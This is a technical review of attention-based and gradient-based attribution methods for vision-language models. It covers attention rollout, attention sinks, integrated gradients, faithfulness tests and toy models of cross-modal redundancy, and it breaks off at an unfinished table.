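# Comparing attention-based and gradient-based explanations of multimodal models

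## What these explanations are supposed to show

A vision-language model takes an image and a text and produces an output that depends on both, such as an answer to a question about the picture or a score for how well a caption fits it. An explainer is a method meant to account for one such output after the model has produced it. It produces an attribution map, which gives a score to each small piece of the image and each piece of the text. People usually view the map as a heatmap over the picture and a row of shaded words. Some explainers take their scores from the model's attention weights, some compute them from gradients, and some combine the two. Different explainers often give conflicting scores for the same output.

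An explainer has to find what the model used to reach its answer, which can differ from where the object is in the image. *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) gives the example of the question "Is there a tennis racket?" about a photograph that contains one. If the model answers "yes", it may have recognised the racket, or it may have recognised a tennis court, where rackets are common. If one explainer highlights the racket and another highlights the player's arm and the court, most people would call the first map right, even though the model may have relied on the court.

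An experiment by Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, suggests that an object's surroundings are often enough for a model to report that the object is present. Their questions came mainly from POPE, a benchmark that *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced to catch models that report objects that are not there. POPE asks "Is there a … in the image?" about photographs in which annotators have marked the objects. Lan and colleagues kept the questions whose true answer is "yes" and blacked out the object. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, answered "yes" for 97% of the intact images, 87% when only the object's own pixels were black, and 71% when its whole bounding box was black. The 71% figure is the better evidence, because blacking out only the object's pixels leaves its shape visible. With the whole box blacked out, Qwen3-VL-8B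 still answered "yes" 84% of the time and Molmo-7B only 46%.

A map is right if its high scores fall on what the model used for that output. Two models can give the same answer about the same photograph for different reasons, and the right map for one would then be wrong for the other. Looking at the photograph therefore can't show whether a map is right.

### Tokens, attention and gradients

The models are transformers, networks that process a sequence of vectors called tokens. A text token represents a word or part of one. An image token usually represents a patch, a small square of the image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels divides into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels.

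Attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. From each token the model computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens (and with its own), turns the results into positive weights that sum to one, and then averages the value vectors with those weights. In the notation of Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*:

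$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad O = A\,V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d_h$ is the length of a query vector. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. The layer adds the output $O$ to each token's existing vector, so a token keeps much of its own content even when it attends to other tokens. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, and the model stacks these layers. With 12 heads in each of 12 layers, one input produces 144 attention matrices, so producing a single map requires choosing among them or merging them.

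A gradient is the rate at which an output number would change if a quantity such as a pixel, a token's vector or an attention weight changed very slightly while everything else stayed fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the model, computes all these rates in one backward pass. Unlike attention weights, gradients can be negative, so they can indicate that a feature lowers the output.

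A gradient-based explanation requires choosing a target score, the number whose gradient is taken. Ky and colleagues use the probability that the model assigns to the exact tokens of its answer. Lan and colleagues also track a margin, $\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$. They found that masking the object shrank this margin even where the answer stayed "yes", so a score of this kind captures losses of evidence that do not change the answer. The answer itself also has to be defined, and *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) distinguishes four ways of reading "yes" or "no" off a model. One of them searches the generated text for the word and ignores which vocabulary entry the model picked. The attention weights from a given run, by contrast, are the same whether the user wants to explain the "yes" or the "no".

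### Where image and text meet

An attention-based explanation can use only the attention weights a model has, which depend on how the model combines its two inputs. Chefer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attention: among text tokens, among image tokens, from text tokens to image tokens, and from image tokens to text tokens. The most common model designs in the studies differ in which of these kinds they include.

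CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), has separate encoders for images and text. Each encoder turns its input into one vector, and the target score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Training raises that similarity for the $N$ matching image-text pairs in a batch and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones. The encoders run independently, as *Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning* (2025) describes, so no attention weight links a word to a patch. The attention inside the image encoder is therefore the same for every caption, but the gradient of the similarity changes with the caption because the score depends on the text vector.

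In *LXMERT*, Tan and Bansal (2019) connect the text and image encoders with cross-attention. Their model is used for visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a text question about an image, among other uses. Nine layers process only the words and five process only the image. The next five layers add cross-attention, in which the words supply queries and the image supplies keys and values, and vice versa. The model therefore has all four kinds of attention, but the two that cross between image and text occur only in these last five layers. An object detector picks out 36 objects, which serve as the image tokens instead of patches, so a map over these tokens cannot single out anything the detector missed.

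VisualBERT (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2019) is simpler. It too starts from detected regions, but it puts them in one sequence with the words and runs ordinary self-attention over the whole sequence. The attention matrices in every layer therefore contain all four kinds of attention as blocks. For both LXMERT and VisualBERT, Chefer and colleagues build a map from the row for the classification token, a special token from which the model makes its prediction.

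Mixing image and text early helps VisualBERT a little. It scored 70.8% on VQA, while a variant that combined them only at the very end scored 68.2%. Early mixing also makes the attention weights harder to interpret. After a few layers, a word token already contains information from the image, so a weight on that word in layer 10 may be an indirect weight on an image region.

Most recent models follow the design of LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). CLIP's image encoder produces patch vectors $Z_v$, and a trained matrix $W$ converts them into vectors $H_v$ of the same size as the language model's word vectors. The language model receives these vectors before the question. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes them as a short sequence of "visual words". *LatentLens* (2026) calls this a common way to turn a language model into a vision-language model, and Lan and colleagues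 describe the models they study, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, in similar terms. The language model generates its answer token by token, and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Question and answer tokens can therefore attend to the image, but image tokens that precede the question cannot attend to it.

| Design | Example | Where image and text meet | Attention between words and image |
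|---|---|---|---|
| Separate encoders | CLIP | In the final similarity score | None |
| Encoders joined by cross-attention | LXMERT | In the last five layers | Both directions, in those layers |
| One encoder over concatenated tokens | VisualBERT | In every layer | Both directions, in every layer |
| Language model that reads image tokens | LLaVA, Qwen-VL | In every layer of the language model | From question and answer to image |

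Gradients are available in all four designs, since the target score always depends on both inputs.

A further complication in the LLaVA design is that the image encoder mixes information between patches before the image tokens reach the language model. When Lan and colleagues randomly deleted 75% of the image tokens after encoding, the POPE accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B fell by only about 3%. When they instead blacked out 75% of the image before encoding, accuracy dropped from 94% to 76% and from 95% to 77%, respectively. Part of the gap may arise because random deletion leaves some tokens from every part of the image. But the same study found that tokens from different parts of the image grow steadily more alike in the deeper layers of the encoder, which suggests that mixing also contributes. An explanation method that gives an image token a high score and then highlights the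 matching square of the image relies on the token still representing that square, which is only loosely true.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

People judge an attribution map by its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model used, and by its plausibility, which is how well it matches what a person expects to see highlighted. The literature has not always distinguished the two. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed work from 2020 to early 2024 on explaining attention-based models, most of it on vision-language and language-only models. They found that attention-based explainers were the most common kind, that evaluation was largely unsystematic, and that the field had no agreed definition of a valid explanation.

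*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) illustrates how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A model receives a chest X-ray and a patient's clinical notes and concludes that the patient has pneumonia. One explainer produces a heatmap over the lungs, another highlights words about symptoms in the notes, and a doctor would find both sensible. But the X-ray shows no sign of pneumonia, and the model based its conclusion on the phrase "common cold" in the notes, so the lung heatmap is unfaithful. The example is not an experimental result, though Agarwal cites earlier work on radiology systems that predicted disease from text templates without meaningfully assessing the images.

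The opposite case is harder to recognise. Ky and colleagues show maps for the question "Is there a person in the image?", where the person stands at the far right edge of a boat. Two explainers designed for vision-language models, TAM and LLaVA-CAM, put almost all their weight on cattle in the centre. Attention rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers, mainly highlighted a piece of machinery in the foreground. Ky and colleagues attribute this to the explainers' bias towards central objects, and they may be right. However, working boats usually have a crew, so the model may have inferred the person from the scene. If it did, a faithful explainer should highlight the scene. Although the maps look wrong, nobody can tell whether they are just by looking at them.

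Researchers therefore test a map by changing the input. A removal test deletes the features that the map ranks highest, or restores them to a blank, blurred or masked reference input, and records how the target score changes. If the model relied on those features, the score should fall early as they are deleted and rise early as they are restored.

Ky and colleagues ran the deletion version on the tennis racket, replacing the explainer's output with a box that a human annotator had drawn around the racket, which is about as plausible as a map can be. The target score hardly changed. They take this to mean that the text of the question made up for the missing patches. The results of Lan and colleagues suggest that the rest of the photograph probably supported the answer more than the wording did. With no image at all, the accuracy of their seven models on POPE fell to between 50% and 57%,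 close to guessing, but with only the object blacked out, the models usually still answered "yes". In either case, the flat curve shows that the model did not need the racket, but not whether it used the racket when it was there. Much of the dispute over how to test explainers is about that difference.

### Who relies on the maps

Developers use attribution maps to look for shortcuts, regularities in the data that yield correct answers for the wrong reason. If the model inferred the racket from the court but the map highlights the racket, the developer sees nothing to fix. The model then makes mistakes in scenes where the context is misleading. POPE includes a set of questions designed to test this, such as asking about skis in a picture of snowboarding.

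An explanation can lead a clinician to count the same evidence twice. The doctor in Agarwal's example sees a heatmap over the lungs and may conclude that the model checked the diagnosis against the X-ray, when it only repeated what the notes suggested. The doctor may then treat the patient for a pneumonia that the image does not show.

Auditors need the maps to establish the grounds for a system's decisions. Ky and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act, which they read as requiring traceability and a right to explanation for high-risk systems. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, which a convincing but unfaithful map would encourage. Outside auditors cannot produce these maps through the commercial interfaces to proprietary systems, which do not expose the internal attention weights and gradients that the explainers need.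 Partly for this reason, Ky and colleagues compared only open models of roughly two to seven billion parameters, so their results do not directly cover the large commercial systems that an auditor may have to examine.

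## Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights are the easiest starting point for an attribution map. The model already computes them to produce its output, and each weight links one token to another, so an explainer only has to select some of them and overlay them on the image. However, the weights record only how tokens were mixed, and the model also does a lot of processing on a patch's information before and after that step. A large weight on a patch therefore may not mean that the model used the patch, although that is the obvious interpretation.

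### Reading a map from raw attention

The simplest explanation method uses raw attention weights, with no processing beyond averaging. The user has to choose a row of the attention matrix, a set of heads and a layer, and each choice can change the resulting map.

Each row of the attention matrix shows one token's attention to the others. In a LLaVA-style model, the vector at the last prompt token predicts the first word of the answer. To explain a one-word answer such as "yes", an explainer therefore takes that token's row and keeps the entries for the image tokens. A longer answer has one such row for each generated token. The row for the word "racket" in the question would instead show where the model attended while processing the question, which may differ from where it attended when predicting the answer.

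Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that some attention heads concentrate on the object a question names, while others spread their weights over scattered patches. Averaging over all heads mixes the two. Picking only the heads whose maps look plausible avoids this, but it does not show that those heads drove the answer.

An attention-based explanation also depends on which layer the weights come from. According to *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025), shallow layers attend mainly to text, and deeper layers concentrate on a few image regions that hold evidence for the answer. The pattern varies between models. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention over the image sharpened abruptly at layer 2 of 32 and then barely changed for about 28 layers. In Qwen2-VL-7B, it sharpened again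 at layers 17 and 25.

The recipe of Mann and colleagues is typical. For each layer $l$ they average the weights over all $H$ heads and all $T$ answer tokens, then rescale the result so that it sums to one over the image patches $s$:

$$m^{(l)}_s = \frac{1}{HT}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^{(l,h)}_{ts}, \qquad \tilde m^{(l)}_s = \frac{m^{(l)}_s}{\sum_{s'} m^{(l)}_{s'}}$$

The rescaling makes the map easy to display but hides how much attention the image received in total. The map looks the same whether the image received 60% of the answer token's attention or 2%. Small shares are common. *AnswerMap* (2026), which proposes a competing explanation method, cites earlier work in which image tokens received almost none of the attention in deep layers.

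### Attention rollout

Because tokens mix from layer to layer, a weight on a patch in a deep layer does not reveal where in the image the information came from. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace it back to the input. Rollout takes each layer's attention matrix, averaged over heads, and averages it again with the identity matrix $I$. It then multiplies the results across all $L$ layers:

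$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{(l)} + I\right), \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)}\,\hat A^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat A^{(1)}$$

The identity matrix represents the part of each token's vector that a layer passes on unchanged. The map comes from the answer token's row of $R$.

Suppose a two-layer model processes two image patches, A and B, and an answer token, T. In layer 1, A attends to B with weight 0.8 and to itself with weight 0.2, while B and T each attend only to themselves. In layer 2, T attends only to A. Raw attention from layer 2 gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, even though A took most of its new information from B in layer 1.

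Rollout first averages with the identity. A's row in layer 1 becomes 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and T's row in layer 2 becomes 0.5 for A and 0.5 for T. Multiplying the layers then gives T's scores for A, B and T, in that order:

$$R_T = 0.5\,(0.6,\ 0.4,\ 0) + 0.5\,(0,\ 0,\ 1) = (0.3,\ 0.2,\ 0.5)$$

So A gets 0.3, B gets 0.2, and the answer token gets 0.5. B now receives some credit, which is the point of the method.

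The size of that credit depends heavily on the averaging step. Without the identity matrix, the same multiplication gives A 0.2 and B 0.8, which reverses the ranking of the patches. Rollout fixes the split between old and new content at one half for every token in every layer, but a real layer may change one token's vector almost completely and another's very little.

Rollout has another weakness in models that generate text. Tokens in these models cannot attend to later ones, so the first token attends only to itself. Each multiplication can therefore move score only towards the start of the sequence, and any score that reaches the first token stays there. In a deep model, much of the score moves from the image to the start-of-text marker. The image patches that still score highly may do so partly because of their position in the sequence.

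Like raw attention, rollout also gives the same map for "yes" as for "no".

### What a weight leaves out

A map of attention weights can give the wrong ranking of how much each patch contributes to a token, because the layer multiplies each weight by a value vector, and value vectors differ greatly in length. A patch with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06 to the token. A patch with a weight of 0.3 and a value vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.6, which is ten times as long, but the map ranks this patch lower.

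Kang and colleagues use a measure from earlier work that corrects for this. The contribution of token $j$ to token $i$ in one head is

$$c_{ij} = \left\lVert A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV} \right\rVert$$

where $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$ as it enters the layer, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ converts it into what the head would add to another token. The measure needs the model's parameters as well as its attention weights, but no gradients.

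A vector's length does not capture its direction. Two patches can add long vectors that point in opposite directions and cancel out, or the direction in which a patch moved the token may have no effect on a later layer. Between attention steps, the model also runs feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and do not appear in any attention matrix. Mann and colleagues measured the correct answer's lead over its nearest competitor at each layer. In the layer where image information had the most effect, feed-forward processing accounted for between 48% and 82% of the growth in that lead, depending on the model.

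Attention weights also cannot be negative, so they don't show whether an input raises or lowers an answer's score. Suppose a model answers "no" to "Is the street empty?" because of one pedestrian. The pedestrian's patch lowers the score for "yes" and raises the score for "no", but it has the same positive weight whichever answer is being explained. A person who reads the map as evidence for "yes" would wrongly conclude that the patch supports that answer. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) proposes a test meant to expose such polarity errors.

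### Attention sinks

The weights in a row must sum to one, so a head has to place its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes this constraint as a widely discussed explanation for attention sinks, which are tokens that receive very large weights but carry little information. In LLaMA and other common language models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. In image encoders, the sinks are usually patches of plain background. Vision-language models have sinks in both the text and the image.

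Kang and colleagues worked out how to identify the ones in the image. They noticed that some patches drew high weights from every word, in the same positions whether the word was "knife" or "cup". The cause therefore had to lie in the patches. When they inspected the vectors of these patches, they found extreme values in a few fixed dimensions, the same ones that are extreme in the marker that opens the text. In LLaVA-1.5-7B these are dimensions 1415 and 2533. The test compares the larger of the two values with the typical size of the $D$ entries in the vector:

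$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\,2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}}$$

A token counts as a sink if $\phi(x)$ is at least 20. The high-attention patches fell into two clearly separate groups on this measure, so the exact threshold matters little.

The researchers then blocked the text tokens from attending to the image sinks. Performance hardly changed, but it fell markedly when they blocked the same number of random image tokens instead. The sinks also contributed much less than other image tokens when the measurement included the value vectors.

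In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) deleted the sink tokens from the input. LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score across their benchmarks was 52.7 before the deletion and 52.7 or 52.8 afterwards, depending on which sinks they removed. They also found that sink tokens from different photographs had nearly identical vectors, with cosine similarities above 0.95. High attention on a sink token therefore reveals almost nothing about the photograph.

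The attention going to sinks appears to serve a purpose. When Fan and colleagues deleted the image sinks, the attention moved to sinks in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the text. Kang and colleagues redirected attention from sinks to informative patches. Doing this in every head left LLaVA-1.5-7B unable to produce answers, and its benchmark scores fell to zero. Doing it only in heads that already focused on image content raised the model's accuracy on POPE from 84.8% to 85.9%. Both results fit the idea that many heads need a harmless place for surplus attention to go.

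Attention sinks severely affect attribution maps. *Hawkeye* (2026), a study of reading illegible text with vision-language models, measured the effect in models of about 4 and 8 billion parameters. Out of a median of 944 image tokens, two or three sinks, which are patches without content, held 41% of the attention in the smaller model and 32% in the larger. In the median image, one of these sinks was the brightest point on the map for at least 98% of the tokens.

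Sinks can also distort comparisons between models. In an early version of the *Hawkeye* experiments, fine-tuning seemed to spread the model's attention more widely. The effect appeared only when the analysis included sinks, and the final study omits the claim. Filtering out sinks before interpreting an attention map is therefore sensible, although the dimensions that identify them depend on the underlying language model.

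### The dispute over attention as explanation

The debate over whether attention explains a model's predictions began with text models. In 2019 most of the models studied were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running vector for each position. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of these vectors, and the model used the result to classify the text. Each model had only one set of attention weights, so researchers did not have to choose a layer.

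Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with two other measures of importance: the gradient for each word, and the change in output when they left the word out. The rankings often agreed only weakly. They then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the trained model fixed. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that still gave nearly the same prediction, and often found them. They argued that if two very different heatmaps go with the same prediction, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

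The two experiments are not equally strong evidence. Disagreement between attention and gradients shows that at least one of the measures is wrong, but not which. The search for alternative attention weights does not rely on a second explanation method. It shows that the output did not depend on the particular weights the model used, at least once the recurrent network had processed the text. By that stage each position's vector also contained information about the neighbouring words, so it is less surprising that attention could shift without much effect on the output.

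In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set one attention weight to zero, rescaled the others, and recorded how the output changed. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but it seldom changed the model's decision. They then removed weights from the largest down until the decision changed, which often meant removing a large share of them. The decision generally changed after fewer removals when they ranked the weights by their gradients, or by the product of weight and gradient. Attention weights were therefore a noisy guide to importance, and gradients added information to them.

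In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace that a model learns its attention together with its other parameters, so weights inserted afterwards are not weights the model would have produced. They also rejected the demand that an explanation be unique, because a prediction may have several adequate explanations.

In their own experiments, they first checked the datasets by fixing the attention weights to be equal and retraining. On some datasets accuracy barely fell, so attention was unnecessary there and those datasets could not show whether attention explains predictions. They also trained complete models to match the original predictions while making attention as different as possible. How well this worked varied by dataset. Finally, they used each set of weights in a simpler model that processed every word without its context. Weights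 from the original model helped the simpler model more than those from the adversarially trained one, so the original weights had captured real information about which words mattered.

The disagreement is partly about what an explanation has to do. The 2019 results are strong evidence against attention if a map must identify the only route to the output, but attention often meets the weaker standard of pointing to words that were useful for the task. An auditor who wants to know why a model made a particular decision needs something closer to the stricter standard, and Serrano and Smith's erasure experiments are the most directly relevant to it.

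*AnswerMap* ran a comparable test on Qwen3-VL-4B, a current vision-language model. For each question the model had answered correctly, *AnswerMap* divided the image into 64 cells, greyed out the eight that a map ranked highest, and asked the question again. TextVQA consists of questions about text in images, and GQA of questions about objects and their relations.

| Cells removed | TextVQA answers that changed | GQA answers that changed |
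|---|---|---|
| Top cells, raw attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Top cells, raw attention, last layer | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Top cells, attention rollout | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random cells | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Raw attention beat random deletion by a factor of about two on TextVQA but did no better than chance on GQA. Rollout was close to chance on both. Attention failed to identify cells that affected the GQA answers. Occlusion greys out one cell at a time and records the change in output, and deleting the cells it ranked highest changed 18.2% of those answers.

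This is good evidence against attention maps as people commonly use them, but weaker evidence against attention as a source of information. The maps still contained their sinks, which *AnswerMap* blames for their poor performance. When a map's brightest cells are sinks, deleting those cells mostly removes background. Results also depend on the model. *AnswerMap* had each model point to an object and checked whether the map was bright there. Attention scored 0.38 for Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.63 for the 8-billion-parameter version, where chance is 0.5. According to *AnswerMap*'s summary, *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that results also vary between inputs, and that for many inputs no single attended region was necessary for the answer.

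### Focused attention and correct answers

People also trust an answer more when the attention map shows one tight spot than when the attention is scattered, which they take as a sign that the model is guessing. Mann and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They used entropy to measure how widely the attention spread over the patches, counted the separate clusters that the strongest attention formed, and correlated both measures with whether the answer was correct.

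Across 3,090 pooled examples, the correlation was 0.001 for the number of clusters and −0.012 for entropy. The 95% confidence intervals lay within about 0.05 of zero, which rules out all but a very weak linear relationship. A classifier trained on eleven such features, with access to the correct labels, reached 52% to 55% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

LLaVA's attention maps contain some information about whether its answers are correct, but little of it lies in how focused the maps look. A larger classifier given the complete maps from all 32 layers distinguished correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.725, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given the model's internal vectors at a single layer reached 0.956.

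The study's examples suggest why the correlation vanished. In about 15% of the LLaVA failures the researchers inspected, attention formed a single tight spot on the relevant object. In about 22% of correct cases, attention was scattered, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy. Wide attention suits such questions, so the same measure has opposite meanings for different questions, and pooling the questions cancels much of any relationship.

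Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 points in PaliGemma. The researchers conclude that attention is causally necessary even though its shape does not predict correctness. They may be right, but they report no comparison with masking a random 30% of patches, and no figure for Qwen2-VL. Masking that much of any image would probably lower accuracy. The drop shows that the masked patches held useful information, but not that attention picked them out better than chance.

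*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same correlations. It shares all seven of the other study's authors, as well as its models, sample size, confidence intervals and code, so the two count as one result.

Even a well-established zero correlation with correctness would not make attention maps unfaithful, because a faithful map shows what the model used, whether or not the answer was right. A model can use the right patch and misread it, and developers need faithful maps of such errors to fix them. For example, PaliGemma was asked "Is the dog wearing a collar?" about a dog that was wearing one. Its attention was tightly concentrated on the dog, but it answered "no". If the answer came from the dog's patches, the map was faithful even though the answer was wrong.

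An attention map can be unfaithful even when the model's answer is correct. For example, a model may use the court to infer that an image contains a tennis racket, even though its attention weights are highest on the racket.

*Seeing but Not Believing* reports that models often attend to the right evidence while answering wrongly, and describes this as perceiving the evidence but failing to use it. If that description is accurate, the highlighted region did not influence the answer, and the attention map is an unfaithful explanation of it. If the model did use the region but misinterpreted it, the same map is faithful. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports cases with the same ambiguity, in which attention lands on the correct region but the generated text gives the wrong attribute. Determining whether the model used the region requires changing the region and observing the effect on the answer,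 because the attention map can look the same in both cases.

One method for improving accuracy intervenes on the input by highlighting the regions that deep layers attend to, then runs the model again. Accuracy rises without any further training, which suggests that deep attention often locates useful evidence. However, the improved answer comes from a different input, so the gain does not establish what produced the original answer.

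### Models trained to attend to their evidence

Most of the models discussed so far learned their attention only as a by-product of learning to answer, but training can also target attention directly. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) added a small module to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. When the model writes down something it needs to check in the image, the module attends to the image and returns the result to the language model as 32 extra vectors. During training, the model earned an additional reward if the module's attention resembled a map from a separate image-text model and the final answer was correct.

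The researchers then masked the regions to which the module attended most and tested the model on V* Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about fine details such as an object's colour or its position relative to another object. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 36.5%, but only to 77.7% when they masked the same number of random regions. Guessing would give an accuracy close to 36.5%, so the most-attended regions held nearly everything the model needed.

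This result is far stronger than the 8.2 and 11.3 points of Mann and colleagues, and it includes the random control that theirs lacks. It does not validate attention maps in general, because the map comes from the added module, not from the language model's own attention layers. The original Qwen3-VL model did not go through the same test, so it is unclear whether the training is responsible. V* Bench also makes a large drop more likely, because the colour of a small object is rarely evident from the rest of the scene, whereas the presence of a tennis racket often is. Any map that reliably found the relevant object would do well on this test, including a box drawn by a person.

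*NAS-PO* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of training. It compares a model trained only with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, with one trained with an added objective based on its attention to the image. The test removes either the 15% of image patches with the most attention or the 15% with the least, and records how often the answer changes. The gap between the two rates was 0.13 for the GRPO-only model and 0.31 for the attention-trained model. Attention therefore had some bearing on the answers even without the added objective, which more than doubled the gap.

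However, attention can match a model's written reasoning better because the reasoning has become vaguer. In *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026) trained models to attend to the image regions that their written reasoning mentions. The models adapted mainly by writing shorter reasoning steps that referred to larger regions, which existing attention patterns could match more easily. Attention to the mentioned regions did rise when the researchers held the text constant. But a simple score for how well attention matches the reasoning would have credited the model for both changes, even though vaguer reasoning gives a reader less to check.

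## Gradient attributions

Unlike attention weights, gradients are specific to one answer and carry a sign. But a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while people usually want to know how the presence of an object or word affected the answer. Gradient-based explainers differ mainly in how they use gradients to estimate this larger effect.

### Four explainers and their questions

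Let $f(x)$ be the target score and $x_i$ the vector of token $i$, with entries $x_{ik}$. The plain gradient is

$$g_{ik} = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{ik}}$$

Each entry of the gradient $g_i$ measures how fast the score would change if the matching entry of token $i$'s input vector changed slightly. Users often reduce $g_i$ to one number per token by taking its length, which has no sign.

Input times gradient multiplies each entry by its gradient and adds the results for each token:

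$$s_i = \sum_k x_{ik}\, g_{ik}$$

Gradient-times-input estimates how much the model's output score would fall if a token's vector shrank to zero, assuming that the score kept changing at its current rate. In a linear model without a constant term, this assumption holds, and the token attributions add up exactly to the output score.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dropped the assumption of a constant rate. Their explainer, integrated gradients, starts from a reference input $x'$, moves in a straight line to the real input, and adds up the gradients on the way:

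$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients measures how much each feature contributes to the change in score between the reference input and the real one. In practice, the method approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, and each point needs its own pass through the network.

Grad-CAM works on a layer inside the network. Let $H_{pk}$ be the activation of feature $k$ at position $p$ in the image, with $P$ positions in all:

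$$w_k = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial H_{pk}}, \qquad M_p = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k H_{pk}\Big)$$

The weight $w_k$ is the feature's average effect on the score, so the map is bright where features that raise the score are active. Averaging over positions reduces noise in the individual gradients, but it treats a feature as equally important wherever it occurs. The map is only as fine as the layer's grid of positions, and in its usual form it covers only the image.

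### Completeness

The scores from integrated gradients add up to the change in the target score, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

At each point on the path, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum of each feature's gradient multiplied by how fast that feature is changing. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up these rates from the start of the path to the end gives the total change in the score.

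*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness makes the size and sign of a score meaningful. If the target score is a probability, a patch with a score of 0.2 accounts for 20 percentage points of the difference. Completeness also helps check the calculation, because if the scores do not add up to the difference, the sum usually used too few points.

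Completeness determines the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the features. An explainer could restore the whole image before the text, and the scores would still add up to the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to features that play identical roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such uniqueness results depend on fixing the class of explainer and the path in advance.

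Sundararajan and colleagues also give an example in which the best way to split credit between two features is subjective. The score is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the reference input is (0, 0) and the real input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the whole path. Restoring the features one at a time and averaging over both orders gives each feature half.

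### Two toy models

Two very small models show what these explainers can and cannot distinguish. Let $u$ be the evidence from the image and $v$ the evidence from the text. Each equals 1 for the real input and 0 when that evidence is absent.

$$f_1 = \min(1,\ u+v), \qquad f_2 = u\,v$$

In the first model, either modality alone is enough for the full score. This is cross-modal redundancy, which Ky and colleagues consider common in vision-language models. The second model needs both modalities, which is cross-modal synergy. Both models score 1 on the real input and 0 at (0, 0).

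For the real input, $u+v$ is 2, above the cap of 1, so small changes to $u$ or $v$ don't affect $f_1$. Its gradient and input times gradient are both (0, 0). The gradient of $f_2$ is $(v, u)$, which is (1, 1) here.

These results differ, but neither describes its model well. A model whose output depends on neither input would also get (0, 0). The scores for $f_2$ add up to 2, twice the output, and the model $u+v$, which contains no interaction, would get the same scores.

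Integrated gradients from (0, 0) follows the path $u = v = \alpha$. In $f_1$ the sum $2\alpha$ reaches the cap at $\alpha = 0.5$, so the gradient is 1 before that point and 0 after it. In $f_2$ the gradient for $u$ is $v$, which equals $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_u(f_1) = \int_0^{0.5} 1\, d\alpha = 0.5, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_u(f_2) = \int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = 0.5$$

The text gets the same scores by symmetry. Integrated gradients therefore returns (0.5, 0.5) for both models and cannot tell redundancy from synergy.

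The result changes if the reference input blanks the image and keeps the text. Completeness then requires the attribution to $u$ to equal the whole change in output from removing the image evidence, which is 0 for $f_1$ and 1 for $f_2$.

| Explainer | Scores (u, v) for min(1, u+v) | Scores (u, v) for uv |
|---|---|---|
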